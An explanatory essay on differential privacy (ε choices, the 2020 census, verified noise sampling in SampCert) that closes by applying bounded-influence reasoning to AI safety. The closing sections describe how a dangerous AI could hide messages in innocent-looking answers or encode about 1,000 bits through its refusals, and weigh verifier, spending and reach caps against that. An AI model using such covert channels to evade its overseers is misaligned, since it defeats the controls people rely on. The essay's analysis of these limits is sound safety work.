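Raising ε from 1 to 10 makes the factor it allows about 8,000 times as large, not ten times. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) gives an example like Anna's, in which a manager thinks an employee is 50 percent likely to answer "no" in a survey. With the example's privacy setting, there is at least a 99 percent chance that the manager's estimate will stay between 48 and 52 percent after the manager sees the totals.

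These conversions assume that the attacker's beliefs about the other people in the data do not depend on the person in question, an assumption Pathiraja and Reiter (2026) spell out in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*. It can fail with a contagious disease. If five members of a household are either all infected or all healthy, the count changes by 5 instead of 1, and at an ε of 1 the odds can change by a factor of e^5, or about 148.

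The protection a given ε provides also depends on the unit it applies to. In another example from NIST's draft, a coffee stand sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. If the program protects each purchase separately, an attacker may still be able to tell whether that customer bought fewer than 30 lattes or more than 200. To hide this, the program has to protect all of a customer's purchases together, which requires more noise.

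### From the proof to the running program

The proof doesn't apply if the program adds the wrong noise. Computers usually round the numbers they calculate with, and after rounding, some outputs may be possible when the true count is 12 but impossible when it is 11. Publishing one of these would reveal that Anna was counted, whatever ε the company had chosen. Researchers have used flaws of this kind to attack real systems.

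*Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with SampCert, which is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. SampCert's more than 12,000 lines of proof cover the definition of differential privacy, the rule for adding up ε, and programs that draw two common kinds of noise. The programs use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, so rounding can't cause leaks. Amazon Web Services uses them in its privacy product.

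Mathematically, SampCert is a small version of what guaranteed-safe AI requires. The inequality with e^ε is the safety specification, and Lean is the verifier. The world model contains no people and little more than a program and a source of random bits. Even this small model can be incomplete. The time a program takes to draw a random number may depend on the number, so someone who times it might learn something about the noise. De Medeiros and colleagues leave such leaks to future work. Engineers must also trust the translation of the Lean code into the code that Amazon runs.

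### Choosing ε

The 2020 US census was the most prominent use of differential privacy. The Census Bureau had to publish detailed figures for redrawing voting districts and was legally required to keep people's answers confidential. In its early demonstration data, the ε for the tables on persons was 4.0. The Bureau raised it to 10.3 after more than 600 test runs, according to its *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). The California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy* describes the accuracy target used in the tuning. In any area of at least 500 people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share had to be within 5 percentage points of the counted value at least 95 percent of the time.

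For the final redistricting file, the Bureau set ε at 17.14 for persons and 2.47 for housing units, 19.61 in total, according to the National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023). Taken at face value, an ε of 17.14 allows the odds to change by a factor of about 28 million. An attacker who gave something a one-in-a-million chance could end up 96 percent sure of it.

That is a worst case, and nobody has shown that attackers can come close to it. The Bureau spread the budget over many tables, and *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that the Bureau's own tests found protection against one kind of attack even at a larger ε. But the protection then depends on those tests, as in ordinary safety engineering, and the proof contributes little. News Center Maine (2021) quoted the demographer Steven Ruggles as saying that the inventors of differential privacy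 would regard such a high ε as "pointless". The Bureau had still refused some requests for accuracy, saying that nearly perfect figures for single blocks would have made it impossible to protect people (Census Bureau, 2021).

Car regulators also weighed practical drawbacks, but they had an injury curve, so they knew roughly how much risk they were permitting. The Bureau could measure how much accuracy would be lost at each ε but had no curve showing how many people would lose a job or a friend at an ε of 4 or 17. No experiment has produced such a curve, which would require knowing how often attackers exploit published statistics and what happens to the victims.

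Without a curve, people rely on rules of thumb. NIST's draft describes an ε of 1 or less as strong protection in most cases, but many organizations use values up to 20. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) observes that guidance on choosing ε has mostly consisted of lists of the values others have used. Pathiraja and Reiter propose deciding first how far an attacker's odds may rise. For a single count, a publisher willing to let the odds at most double would need an ε of ln 2, or about 0.69. This makes the decision easier to discuss, though someone still has to justify the limit.

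*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) advises organizations on how to judge claims of privacy protection. NIST published the final version in March 2025, and Gary Howarth, who co-wrote it, said in NIST's announcement that there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

In June 2026, the US government abandoned the method for its main statistics. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) forbids the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding random noise to anything they publish. They must instead make figures coarser, such as by rounding them or using ranges, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The order's stated primary objective is accuracy.

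The change removes the proved limit. Suppose the company publishes only that between 20 and 29 employees are in treatment. A manager who knows that exactly 19 other employees are in treatment can conclude that Anna is too. Without her, the company would have published "10 to 19", so her inclusion raises the probability of publishing "20 to 29" from zero to one, which no finite value of ε allows. Coarse figures may still protect most people in practice, but their publisher can't state a bound that holds whatever the attacker already knows.

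The Census Bureau, in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), calls the order a positive shift and says it does not affect data already published, including the 2020 census. The Bureau also concedes that the permitted methods can reduce detail for small areas and groups. The Association of Public Data Users warns in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that the order will result in less privacy, less usable data, or both.

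### Why the proof needs no model of the victim

Differential privacy says nothing about how bad it would be for Anna if her manager knew. It limits how much her data can change the probability of any consequence of the publication:

P(H > h, with her data) ≤ e^ε × P(H > h, without her data)

This holds for every harm H and every level h, as long as Anna's data affect her only through what the company publishes. Suppose Anna would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing her job that year if her data were left out of the count. At an ε of 1, including her data can raise this chance to at most 2.7 in 1,000. Calculating this limit doesn't require predicting how the manager reads statistics or what he thinks of depression.

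A model of people that allows every reaction to every message can't be used to prove anything about a chatbot. The privacy proof also allows every reaction, but it compares two situations in which the same people would react to the same output in the same way. The outputs are almost equally likely in both situations, so the reactions are too. The definition also includes a baseline, the same publication without Anna's data, so nobody has to argue about what would otherwise have happened.

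The proof limits only a ratio, so if Anna's job was already at high risk, it still is. To get a guarantee of the form P(H > h) ≤ p, someone has to estimate the probability without her data, perhaps from the records of similar employees. At an ε of 10 the limit is useless for Anna's job, because 22,026 times 1 in 1,000 is more than 1.

Several kinds of privacy harm are outside the limit:

- Anna may lie awake because she told the company about her illness at all. This distress comes from handing over the data, and it would occur even if the company published nothing.
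- If hackers steal the original records, the noise in the published figures is irrelevant.
- A study may find that people who work night shifts are more often depressed, and an insurer may then charge all of them more, including Anna. She would pay more even if she had refused to take part, so differential privacy doesn't count this as a loss of her privacy.

Differential privacy deliberately allows inferences about a person from facts about her group. In the example from NIST's draft, if statistics show that most people named Joe like pumpkin spice lattes, anyone can guess that a particular Joe does. An older definition of privacy would have forbidden statistics that improve guesses about an individual, but later work showed that this is generally impossible if researchers are to learn anything useful. Computer scientists got a definition they could use in proofs by leaving out part of what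 people mean by a violation of privacy, and that part may be the one that matters to someone whose insurer overcharges her because of her group.

Developers can also train an AI model with differential privacy, by limiting how much each person's data can affect the training and adding noise. The guarantee protects the people whose data went into the model, but it does not protect users from what the model tells them.

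### One bit at a time

The privacy proof works because it limits the system's influence without assuming how the victim will react. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* applies the same idea to an AI that is too dangerous to talk to directly, for example because it might exploit human psychology. Such an AI could hide a message or a trick in an answer that looks innocent. Ammann proposes having a verifier prove that the answer is correct, that it meets the safety rules, and that no other answer does. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, a choice that conveys at most one bit of information.

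A limit in bits bounds the probability of harm much as ε does. If a coin toss decided whether the AI answers or declines, it would pick the worse option half the time, so an AI that deliberately picks the worse one can at most double the probability of a disaster compared with the coin. With k bits the factor is at most 2^k, and one bit corresponds to an ε of 0.69. Bits also add up as ε does, so over 1,000 questions an AI could use its refusals to send 1,000 bits, enough for a message of about 125 characters.

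This protection makes the AI much less useful. A question such as "What is the shortest route through these 50 towns?" may have a single right answer, and the person asking can break ties with a rule such as alphabetical order. A letter to a grieving friend or a lesson plan has no single right answer. Ammann suggests relaxing the rule by capping how much information the AI's choice among solutions may contain. Choosing among 1,000 equally good work schedules conveys about 10 bits, so the factor is about 1,000. But if an AI can choose each of ten words from 1,000 that would fit, the message conveys about 100 bits, and the factor is about 10^30. A cap low enough to give meaningful protection would therefore rule out conversation.

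The argument also doesn't prevent harm that comes from the question itself. If a company asks for the cheapest staffing plan that meets its orders, the only correct answer may put 100 translators out of work. Even a one-bit answer can be dangerous when a great deal depends on it, as when an AI tells a general whether missiles are on their way.

### Caps on money, reach and messages

Spending caps are simpler. If an AI shopping agent has only a prepaid card with $500 on it, it can lose at most $500 of its owner's money, however cleverly a seller deceives it. The bank can enforce this without knowing sellers' tricks. The cap has to cover everything the agent can owe, because a trading agent that borrows or bets on falling prices can lose far more than it spends. The owner misses bargains that cost more than $500, which most people may accept. But the cap protects only the owner, so if the agent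 buys machine translation, the cap does nothing for the translator who used to do the work.

A cap on market share limits how many people a single fault can reach. Say one million people ask AI systems for medical advice, and the best system misleads 2 percent of its users while its rivals mislead 4 percent. If everyone uses the best system, it misleads 20,000 people. A 10 percent cap on each system's share raises the total to 38,000, but a faulty update to one system can then harm at most 100,000 people instead of a million. A regulator can calculate this without a theory of why people believe bad advice. The regulator would have to count users by underlying model, because ten companies can sell the same model under different names, and a fault in it would reach all their customers.

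Limiting how many messages a chatbot may send each user achieves little by itself, since one message can urge a suicide, and a single open conversation moved opinion far more than eight weeks of covert argument. A cap on the number of people reached gives a firmer limit. If chatbots could discuss politics with at most 1 percent of voters in the month before an election, they could directly change at most 1 percent of the votes and shift the gap between two candidates by at most 2 percentage points, though the voters they persuade might persuade others.

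Even that limit would be too loose for a close election, yet it would stop the other 99 percent of voters from asking a chatbot what the candidates propose. It would also block conversations that correct false beliefs, including the kind that have weakened belief in conspiracy theories, because it limits how many people the chatbot reaches regardless of what it tells them.
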